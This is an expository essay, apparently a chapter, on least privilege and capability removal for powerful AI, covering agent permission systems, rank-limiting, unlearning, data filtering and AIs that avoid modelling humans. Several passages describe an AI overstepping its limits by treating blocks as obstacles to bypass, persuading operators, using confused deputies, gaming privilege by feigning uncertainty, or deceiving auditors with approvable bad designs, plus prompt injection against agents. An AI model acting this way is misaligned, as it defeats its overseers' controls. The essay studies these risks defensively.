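Permissions that are each reasonable can also be risky in combination. If the owner of the laptop later lets the backup program use the internet to download updates, the program can send every file to a stranger. The same can happen between agents. If one agent can read a company's contracts, another can email its customers, and the two can exchange messages, they can leak the contracts. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes that people designing a system of agents for a company analyse how the agents' permissions combine, so that they can redesign risky combinations or require approval for them.

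Combinations of knowledge are harder to list. People want a general AI partly because it can combine ideas in ways they haven't thought of. Limiting each search to one domain doesn't prevent dangerous combinations if the AI remembers what it found. It could search chemistry on Monday and biology on Tuesday, and then have the knowledge it needs to form a dangerous idea. The programmers would also have to control what passes from one search to the next.

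The rule also assumes that someone knows what the job requires. It's easy to list what a backup program needs, but a pivotal act is by definition something that people can't yet do, so its developers can't list in advance all the thinking it will take. The AI will fail if they permit too little, and the limit will be useless if they permit too much. They could start with a short list and extend it whenever the AI got stuck, but then they would have to judge many requests about work they don't fully understand.

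### Not searching and being stopped

Operating-system permissions block actions that a program attempts. When the faulty backup program tries to delete files, the system stops it, and this is enough because the program doesn't look for another way to delete them. An AI that searches for ways to achieve its goals might look for one.

Suppose two AIs are designing the brain scanner on computers without internet access. One considers only materials and shapes, and never looks for ways to get more computing power. The other does, works out that the internet would help, and tries to connect. When the connection fails, it treats the block as another engineering problem, and so, unlike the first AI, it is working against its operators. It might look for a flaw in the block, persuade someone to remove it, or get a program that has internet access to act on its behalf. (Security engineers call a program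 misused this way a confused deputy.)

Yudkowsky derives "don't run the search" from his non-adversarial principle, that developers should not build an AI that tries to defeat their safety measures. If the AI does try, the developers have already made a mistake, even if the measures hold.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Bensinger distrusts obstacles because the system may prove stronger than its developers expected. If an obstacle fails for that reason, the AI will already have been looking for the solutions its developers didn't want, whereas an AI that never started looking won't have such a plan ready.

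Obstacles to unauthorised access already had a poor record in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder reported that users could write programs to obtain information without authorisation in every one of the many general-purpose computer systems tested. Even designers who had made security an important objective left flaws, and nobody had a complete method for avoiding them. Humans found those flaws, and a more capable AI would presumably find more. In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised.

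Engineers do, however, know how to build and test obstacles, whereas nobody can yet verify that a neural network never runs a certain kind of search. An obstacle can also record each attempt to get past it. A careful project would therefore try to build an AI that doesn't search for forbidden solutions, but would also put obstacles around it and treat any attempt to pass them as evidence that the AI's design had failed.

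### Permission systems for agents

Most recent work on least privilege in AI is about access to tools. An agent that can read email, edit files and buy things can go wrong even without a bad goal. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent follows them when it reads them. Least privilege limits what the attacker can do through the agent.

Agents have often had far more access than their tasks required. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) contrasts them with ordinary Linux programs, for which administrators can set fixed rules about the requests each program may make to the operating system. An agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not its current task needs them, and vendors advise users to switch tools on by hand as needed.

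*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example of a narrower design. An agent has to calculate a total and then email the result. It has only the calculator during the first step, so a hidden instruction to email someone else would achieve nothing. The same instruction could work during the second step, when the agent has the email tool.

Limiting the choice of tools is therefore not enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can limit privilege:

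- which tools the agent can see;
- whether the current step needs the chosen tool;
- the details of the action, such as who receives the email;
- how much data the tool returns to the model;
- how much authority a sub-agent receives.

In the email example, a limit on recipients would close the gap that remains in the second step. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) focuses on data. In its design, a separate agent handles each task and receives only the information it needs, and any extra rights end as soon as the agent has used them.

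*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks each of an AI agent's tool calls against written policies. General policies allow tools that only read non-sensitive information, because agents often need these to plan. A language model writes further policies for each task and updates them as the work proceeds. This saves people from writing a policy for every task, but it relies on a second model to decide what the agent needs.

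The share of tasks that agents complete under these systems depends heavily on the kind of work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares Progent, using hand-written policies, with another permission system, APC, on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do office tasks while attackers try to inject instructions. No attack succeeded against either system. With attacks under way, agents using Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the workspace tasks, and those using APC completed 58.8% and 86.7%. Two different designs can therefore give similar protection while leaving agents about equally useful. The comparison doesn't show how much the restrictions reduce task completion, which would require testing the same agent without them.

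*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how often a system refuses legitimate actions, how much work it makes for users, and how long it delays the agent, in addition to its effect on task success. It also notes that the field has no agreed criteria, so claims that a system offers security with few drawbacks are hard to compare.

Agents don't choose the least privilege by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models chose such tools more often after a temporary failure. If a weak tool fails once, the model may switch to a stronger one when it could have tried again. These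 agents fall well short of an AI that never looks for more power than it needs, which is a good reason to enforce limits outside the model.

Simply having a tool available can also lead an agent to use it unnecessarily. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority the agent already holds. Under its approach, an agent gets high-risk tools only when the task needs them and someone has authorised their use.

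The security organisation OWASP announced its list of the main security risks of agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the guidance includes a principle of "least agency", under which an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This is closer to the minimality principle than least privilege is, because it covers how much the agent decides for itself as well as what it can access. But an agent with little autonomy may still know a great deal, and the guidance is for organisations that can usually recover from an agent's mistakes.

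### Least privilege inside a model

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, try to limit a model's internal computation. They define privilege as the set of computations a model can perform while answering a request. Their design has a monitor that reads the request, an allocator that sets the level of privilege, and an enforcer that makes the rest of the model unreachable.

The enforcer works on the matrices, or grids of weights, inside the model. The researchers replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*. At privilege level *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

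*W*(*g*) = *B*₍*g*₎*A*₍*g*₎

The level *g* limits the rank of the matrix, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it can respond to. Each higher level includes everything available at the lower ones. Simply cutting the rank of a finished model ruins it, so the researchers train it further at full rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks.

The allocator then has to solve this problem:

minimise the average of *g*, subject to average task score ≥ *u*₀

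where *u*₀ is the performance the developer requires. This is the nearest thing to a formula for the minimality principle, with the capability floor set by *u*₀.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on small language models with simple puzzles, such as deciding which of two strings of letters is longer or whether a string contains "aba". The table gives each model's accuracy and the rank it used, both as percentages of the unrestricted model's. The fixed policy uses the same rank for every question. The stepwise policy starts at the lowest rank and raises it while the model remains uncertain.

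| Model and puzzle | Lowest rank | Fixed rank | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, longer string | 72% accuracy, 6% rank | 93%, 54% | 91%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, contains "aba" | 78%, 6% | 94%, 33% | 90%, 20% |
| Pythia-1B, contains "aba" | 77%, 6% | 92%, 29% | 89%, 14% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, contains "aba" | 97%, 6% | 97%, 6% | 98%, 6% |

For the first two models, the stepwise policy lost about a tenth of the accuracy and used a quarter of the rank or less. Llama could still solve nearly all the puzzles with 94% of the rank gone. This is good for efficiency but discouraging for safety, because it shows that a large cut in rank need not remove an ability. Rauba and colleagues call rank only a proxy for capability and do not assume that any particular rank corresponds to a particular skill.

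They also tested whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They gave Pythia-1B a puzzle about matching brackets, but told it to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At high ranks the model stopped giving correct answers, yet a simple classifier could still read them from its internal activity. At very low ranks the classifier did hardly better than chance. This suggests that the ability had become unavailable at that setting, although a more powerful classifier might have found traces of it.

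The unused weights remain in the model, so the developer can restore full privilege at any time. The method is therefore a form of access restriction, even though it works inside the network. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompts or further training might recover suppressed abilities. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes another method, in which models imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) puts risky subjects in separate modules that developers can leave out.

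The formula minimises average privilege, which is a weakness for a pivotal act, though small puzzles don't reveal it. If a system answers 99 requests at 6% of full rank and one at 100%, its average is about 7%, but it has no limit on the hardest request, and a pivotal act would be the hardest request. The stepwise policy also grants more privilege automatically when the model is uncertain, so a misaligned model that could make itself appear uncertain could raise its own limit. Yudkowsky's design would require a person's approval before any such increase.

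### The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted a dangerous ability in GPT-6 Astra without removing it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The broadly released version finds and repairs security problems in code, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a program to demonstrate that an attack works.

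A small group of testers received the full abilities first. Fortune (2026) reports that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as a tier for approved defenders with safeguards suited to their work.

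OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists several protections, including monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity and training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The monitoring is an obstacle in Bensinger's sense. Refusal training is harder to classify, because it changes what the model is inclined to do without removing its ability to do the work.

Rauba and colleagues point out that a model may still comply eventually even if it refuses almost every time. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting the forbidden answer. Monitoring can get the account blocked long before that, but it doesn't protect against someone who steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

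Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from leading models. Their complaints give OpenAI a reason to loosen the restrictions. It also has a financial reason, since Fortune reports that the company considers cyber-defence sales a critical source of revenue.

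If OpenAI had removed the ability altogether, the testers could not have used it either. Restricting access lets one model serve people with different needs, so it suits a company with many customers. The tiers for Astra mainly limit customers' privileges by restricting who may use its abilities. In a pivotal act, the builders of the first AGI would be the only users, and they would have to limit the privileges of the AI itself.

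## Whether one capability can be removed and another kept

A developer who removes an ability from an AI doesn't have to guard against its use. But removal only helps with a pivotal act if the developer can take out the dangerous ability and keep the ones the act needs. Yudkowsky thinks abilities often overlap so much that nobody can do this.

### Red cars and blue cars

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones at all because it was never trained on them. Training finds patterns that solve the task, and the patterns for driving a red car are very close to those for driving a blue one, so a system that learns the first ability also gets the second, whether or not its makers want it. He repeated the example in *AGI Ruin* to argue more generally that the solutions training finds most easily for problems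 people want solved also work on problems people would rather leave unsolved.

The claim is about what a system can do, not what it chooses to do. Yudkowsky allowed that developers could perhaps align a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but the system would still be able to drive them.

Yudkowsky expects abilities to overlap widely partly because of the human brain, which has areas for vision and for coordinating movement but none for designing cars, even though people design them. He had argued this years earlier against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence for his side because it had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. He also wrote in *Limited AGI* that a general AI has no separate module for each subject.

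To state the objection more exactly, let *W* be everything a system must learn for the wanted task and *D* everything it must learn for the dangerous one. Even a perfect removal leaves the system with *W*, so to do the dangerous task it needs only the part of *D* that is not in *W*. The objection is that this remainder is often small enough to learn easily. For red and blue cars it is almost nothing. For designing molecules and breaking into computers it could be large, and the car example gives no way to estimate it.

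### Facts, skills and problem solving

The size of the remainder depends on what the developer wants to remove:

- A fact is a piece of information, such as the symptoms of measles.
- A skill is the ability to do a kind of work, such as diagnosing patients or finding flaws in software. It requires facts and also practised ways of using them.
- General problem solving is what a system uses in every subject, such as forming a hypothesis, making a plan or noticing a mistake.

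Facts should be the easiest to leave out, since a system can learn to drive without learning the symptoms of measles. Skills are harder to separate because they overlap more. For example, a programmer who finds a security flaw to repair it has already done much of the work of exploiting it. Developers who want a pivotal act can't leave out general problem solving, because the AI has to work out things that people could not.

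### An AI that understands only mathematics

Ngo's counterexample was an AI that understands mathematics, and perhaps several other sciences, more deeply than people do, but understands little else. Developers might train it by having one system propose theorems and another try to prove them. His intuition was that it could become far better than any human mathematician without acquiring goals about the outside world.

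He gave another reason why human minds are a poor guide to such a system, besides the fact that evolution did not shape people for mathematics. People inherit very little knowledge through their genes, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew, and this made people better at unfamiliar tasks. An AI that keeps everything from its training faces less pressure to become good at them.

Yudkowsky agreed with both points but thought mathematics was less separate from other abilities than Ngo supposed. People prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that their ancestors used for chipping stone axes and dealing with each other. If an AI learned the same ways of thinking by doing mathematics, it might be able to apply them to tools and people.

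Yudkowsky's warning that people overestimate how separate such skills are implies that Ngo does too, but not by how much. When Ngo asked what science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky answered that he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. His argument also gives more support to claims about what the AI mathematician could learn than to claims about what it would already know. An AI that had seen only theorems would have no idea what a person is, let alone how to deceive one, but it might learn quickly if it met people.

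### Scores that rise together

Test results seem to support Yudkowsky, because a language model that does well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually does well on others. Statisticians describe such a pattern with a common factor, a single number for each model that helps to predict all its scores:

score on test *j* = *λⱼg* + *eⱼ*

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *λⱼ* is how strongly its score on test *j* depends on *g*, and *eⱼ* is the part of the score that *g* doesn't explain, such as an unusual weakness in one subject. If *g* and the scores each have a variance of 1, and *eⱼ* is uncorrelated with *g*, then *g* explains a share *λⱼ*² of the variance in models' scores on test *j*.

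If *λⱼ* is 0.9, the factor explains 81% of the variance. The remaining 19% has a standard deviation √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the scores themselves. A model could therefore still be clearly worse at one subject than its general ability predicts.

Even a much stronger factor would not prove that abilities are inseparable. Developers usually improve a model at everything at once, by giving it more compute and more text on every subject, so its scores would rise together even if no ability depended on another. Pupils who are good at French tend to be good at chemistry too, but a school that stopped teaching French could still produce chemists. Testing whether developers can separate two abilities requires removing one and measuring the other.

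### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Researchers first tried this on already trained models, an approach called unlearning. One of the strongest methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on other subjects. Further training pushes the model's internal activity on the first collection towards a random pattern, while keeping its activity on the second close to what it was. The model then does badly on the forgotten subject.

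Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly with retraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used the unlearning method RMU to remove biology knowledge from a small model, then trained the model on biology again. After only 50 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, the model performed as well on biology as one that had never unlearned anything.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's activity on unwanted subjects, wore off rapidly when they trained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to the forgotten subject. This training didn't reteach the missing facts, so the model's weights must still have contained them. This kind of unlearning is closer to restricting access to knowledge than to removing it, although it happens inside the model.

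### Leaving out whole documents

A more thorough approach is never to teach the knowledge in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, did this for biology related to biological weapons. Their filter works as follows:

1. A language model reads 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and lists technical terms that rarely occur elsewhere.
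2. A program searches every training document for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contain too few of them to need a closer look, and go straight into the training data.
3. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise the unwanted subjects, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it considers likely to contain them. In the strictest version, the program rejects all of these documents without a second check.
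4. The researchers train a new model from scratch on what is left.

Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the most strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, about the same as guessing. Filtering lowered the average over four general tests only from 56.1% to 55.5%, and a model with a gentler filter in the last stage of training scored 57.9%.

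The filter therefore removed all measurable knowledge on the harder version but only about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version. The remaining advantage may come from knowledge that got past the filter or from skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would have scored 46%.

The filtered models were also slow to relearn the missing material. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is not much training in absolute terms, because anyone with the equipment for 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the harmless substitute they used cost its makers more than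 $200,000.

This test assumes an outsider who has a copy of the model and wants to restore the missing capability. A project attempting a pivotal act would try to keep its only copy secure, so it would have less reason to worry about outsiders than about what the system could learn during its work.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a test more relevant to that problem, in which they gave the models a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well. They lacked the facts but could understand and use them when given them, so a system that can search the internet would regain much of what its developers left out. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of methods withstood both retraining and a supplied passage.

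O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on deliberately wrong biology, to try to replace the missing facts with false ones. This often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on all the data and one without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. The filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. Chen and colleagues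 left relearning to future work.

Their results suggest that a filter is hard to judge before a model is trained on the filtered data. A large language model with written instructions was the best classifier on artificial test documents. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They think the reason may be that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones for the test to predict how well a filter works.

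### Leaving out single words

Sorting training data by whole documents is crude, because many documents mix wanted and unwanted material. A model can learn from a few stray passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is much harder than removing medicine while keeping, say, history. They began with an existing model whose internal features researchers had partly decoded, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical features. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens so that it covered phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier,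 which they ran on all the training data. The most effective version of the method replaced each medical token in the new model's training data with a blank.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared them by effective compute:

slowdown = compute used with filtering ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000, meaning it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead of individual tokens gave a slowdown of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Its biology score fell slightly, but its scores in other sciences and in non-science subjects did not fall noticeably. When asked about health, it still used medical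 words, but almost never correctly. For example, one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as much text to relearn medicine as a model treated with RMU. Filtered models got better at medical text as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap between them widened. If general ability or knowledge of biology easily made up for missing medicine, the gap should have narrowed. But models of this size are far too weak to show what an AGI would do.

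A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model that saw blanks refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusing other questions. The filtered models could recognise medicine as unfamiliar, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to permit one branch of medicine and forbid another would therefore have to decide this before training.

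All these filters require a person or model that already understands the unwanted subject well enough to label it. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the tokens, the filter became much less effective. A stricter filter partly made up for this but also removed more of the useful text.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the model

Shilov and colleagues tried to make labelling errors matter less. Their method, selective gradient masking, lets the model learn the unwanted subject but forces it to store that knowledge in a part that developers can erase. To remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on the English Wikipedia, they did the following:

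1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, consisting of one of its 32 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, they allowed only the reserved part to change.
3. When it trained on a sample of text about other subjects, they switched off the reserved part, so that the rest learned to work without it.
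4. On all remaining text, they trained the whole model normally.
5. After training, they set the weights in the reserved part to zero.

The method works even if some biology text is unlabelled, because once the reserved part begins to specialise, unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they erased the reserved part, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in the comparison had only 64 million parameters.

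In the Wikipedia experiment, biology made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, the model that had lost its reserved part predicted biology worse than models trained on filtered documents. Training took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. The model needed 350 steps to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU.

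This result weakens the argument that developers can't remove a subject because a general system has no separate module for it. Ordinary training doesn't produce a biology module, but developers can change the training so that it does. They could keep a copy of the module and restore it for a single approved task, which would suit Yudkowsky's wish that dangerous thinking be rare and need permission. The project would then have to guard the copy, because the ability would still exist in it.

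The table compares the main experiments. Their effects on the target are not on a common scale, because the researchers used different tests.

| Experiment | Largest model | Removed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strictest filter | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple choice; 36.3% to 24.4% on the harder version | Average down 0.5 points | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps |
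| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Information on weapons of mass destruction | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slowdown of more than 7,000; near chance on medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as much text as after RMU |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Worse at predicting biology than filtered models with equal general performance | About 5% more compute | 350 steps, against 50 after RMU |

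For facts, this is good evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's objection. Four groups of researchers removed a large part of what a model would have known about a subject, with little loss in other subjects. Medicine and biology share a great deal, but less than driving a red car and driving a blue car do.

### Skills, and an attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

It is less clear that the same methods can remove a skill. Most of the tests measured how well models recall facts or predict text, and few required them to complete a long task. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. For example, a statistics chapter that never mentions a disease may still teach a model to interpret a drug trial.

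O'Brien and colleagues discuss a similar problem with tendencies such as using abusive language. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can get it only from a small share of its training documents. Tendencies need no such knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost anything. If they are right, filtering should work on a skill only to the extent that a model has to learn it from a small, recognisable set of documents.

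Breaking into computers is a difficult case by this standard, because almost any text about programming helps with it. Anthropic said that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities when training Claude Opus 4.7, a model it released in 2026 while keeping the more capable Mythos Preview restricted. It reported that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities were less advanced than those of Mythos Preview, and that the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, across a range of benchmarks. The Decoder noted significant gains in reasoning about biological molecules and in finding things on a screen.

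None of this shows that the attempt succeeded. Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so it would probably be worse at attacking computers even if Anthropic had done nothing. A fairer test would use the common-factor formula to predict the model's cyber score from its other abilities, then compare that prediction with the actual score. If the prediction is 70% and the model gets 50%, something has reduced this skill in particular. If it gets 68%, the effort probably achieved little. The best evidence would come from comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the reduction and one without, and checking that the first could still write and repair ordinary software.

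Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk uses, as a careful company would if it were unsure how much of the skill remained. A project working on a pivotal act would have a similar problem, because an AI that designs molecular machines would probably have to write complex simulation software, and would learn a lot about how programs fail.

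### Deriving the missing knowledge again

The models in the filtering experiments were mostly too weak to infer what they had never learned. An AGI might be able to, depending on how much of the missing knowledge follows from what it still knows. Let *K* be the missing knowledge and *R* everything the system still knows. The conditional entropy *H*(*K*|*R*) is how uncertain, in bits, an ideal reasoner who knows *R* would still be about *K*.

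Suppose developers delete every mention of Pythagoras' theorem but keep the axioms of geometry. The theorem's remaining entropy is zero, because the axioms imply it. If they instead delete a random ten-digit telephone number, about 33 bits of entropy remain, and the system can't recover the number by reasoning alone. It would have to look the number up, ask someone, or dial numbers until it reached the right person.

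Much of science lies between these cases. The laws of physics may determine how a new molecule behaves, but the calculation can be so long that an experiment is the only practical way to find out. A system that reasons better can therefore eventually work out missing knowledge that would stop a weaker system.

Suppose a system must derive 20 missing results to complete a dangerous project and can't check any of them. If it has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently, it has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. At 99% each, the chance is 82%. A system that can run experiments or search the internet does better still, because it can find and correct its mistakes one by one. Keeping a system ignorant is therefore a much stronger safeguard when developers also restrict its access to laboratories and networks.

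Rathi and Radford recognise that their favourable trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through a filter or from examples found with a search tool. They think filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason its way to a forbidden answer will probably write out more of its thinking than one that remembers it, giving monitoring software more text to check. This advantage depends on the written reasoning accurately recording what led to the answer.

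A pivotal act makes the problem worse, because the AI's main job is to work out things that no document contains. An AI that could invent a brain scanner from physics and chemistry would presumably be good at filling gaps in neighbouring sciences too. Developers can't remove that ability without giving up the pivotal act. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for the systems that the minimality principle concerns, though it fails for medical facts in small models.

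Removal should last longest for facts that don't follow from any general theory, such as the layout of a particular computer network or the names of the people who run it. Developers could apply the same methods to knowledge of human psychology or machine learning, but a strong reasoner might rediscover some general principles of either. Removing a scientific skill would at most force the system to spend time and effort rebuilding it, and developers would have to notice the attempt before it succeeded.

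## Building an AI that does not model human minds

Knowledge of human psychology is an obvious thing to leave out of the first powerful AI, because several candidate pivotal acts seem to need very little of it. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a task-directed AGI with this limit. It would be extremely good at understanding objects and technology, but would model minds only in the simple ways its developers allow. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, in whose day it was unfashionable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

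The limit also covers other AIs and possibly the AI itself. Arbital lists dangers that this limit might reduce. An AI without detailed models of minds would find it harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers, or to improve itself. It would be less likely to simulate a person so closely that the simulation could suffer. It also could not work out what a hostile superintelligence elsewhere in the universe might want from it.

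Developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building a task-directed AGI, such as getting it to accept correction. But Arbital counts the behaviorist genie as one of the few known ideas for restricting an AI so that it is safer to build but can still perform a pivotal act.

### Two designs

In one design, the AI monitors its own thinking, and whenever a question would lead it to reason about a mind, it passes the question to a set of permitted models. For example, an AI planning a long experiment might want to predict when the local power supply will fail, which depends on when people cook, work and sleep. It would not be allowed to reason about what those people are thinking, but it could use a table of past demand for each hour of the day.

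According to Arbital, this design might need:

- a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human, including indirectly, through something that people affect;
- a class of human models that are useful but too simple to be conscious or to help with manipulation;
- a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person, for every hypothesis the AI considers and every program it writes for itself;
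- a way to stop the AI from modelling distant civilisations;
- some guarantee that all these limits survive when the AI modifies itself.

The nonperson predicate must have no loopholes, yet it must pass enough harmless computations for the AI to think at all. Distant civilisations should be easier to exclude than humans. Nobody has observed aliens, so an AI that ignores them will not misunderstand much else, whereas people have affected almost everything near a laboratory.

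The other design uses an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms its developers know. People would check each new subject before the AI modelled it, and either add it to a list of permitted subjects or refuse. Arbital suggests that simply never permitting subjects such as strategies for manipulating programmers might be most of what is needed. The developers would also have to make sure that the AI never bypassed the list, even by accident, and never built another system that modelled people for it.

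The checking could take an enormous amount of work. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling subject once per second, which comes to 86,400 requests a day. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each request and works eight hours a day, the project would need 900 reviewers.

Both designs require people or software to identify the separate pieces of an AI's thinking, which they can't do with today's neural networks. Developers could try to keep knowledge of psychology out of a network with the filters and removable parts that researchers have tested on biology and medicine. But as the electricity example shows, much of what an AI could learn about people comes from material that isn't about psychology.

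### Independent audits

The most detailed case for avoiding human models is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at MIRI.

In their main example, an AGI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers believe they have probably made it safe. They run it in isolation, first on data about an invented city and then on stranger cities to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable, and the AGI supplies metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers have to decide whether this is enough to go ahead with the real city.

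Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AGI had produced them without modelling people. An AGI that knows only about transport can make a design look good mainly by making it good. An AGI that models approval may instead find a bad design that people would approve, as Yudkowsky also warned, so the developers' judgement is no longer an independent check. This risk is greater if convincing bad designs are easier to find than good ones.

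Let *p* be the share of the AGI's designs that are good, *a* the chance that the auditors approve a good design, and *b* the chance that they approve a bad one. Then

probability that an approved design is good = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that half the designs are good and the auditors approve 90% of those. If only 10% of the bad designs get past them, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AGI has learned to please the auditors and 90% of its bad designs get past them, the chance is only 50%, and the audit has told the developers nothing. (These figures are invented.)

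Leaving out human models doesn't make the audit completely independent. If the auditors reject a design, the developers will probably change the AGI and try again, so they may eventually stop at a bad version that passes. If every version is bad and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure than the one inside an AGI that models approval, because a few rounds of debugging involve far less selection than a search through millions of possible designs.

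### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Developers may also make a mistake when turning a sound theory of safe AI into software. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such a mistake will do more harm if the system's behaviour depends on what people want.

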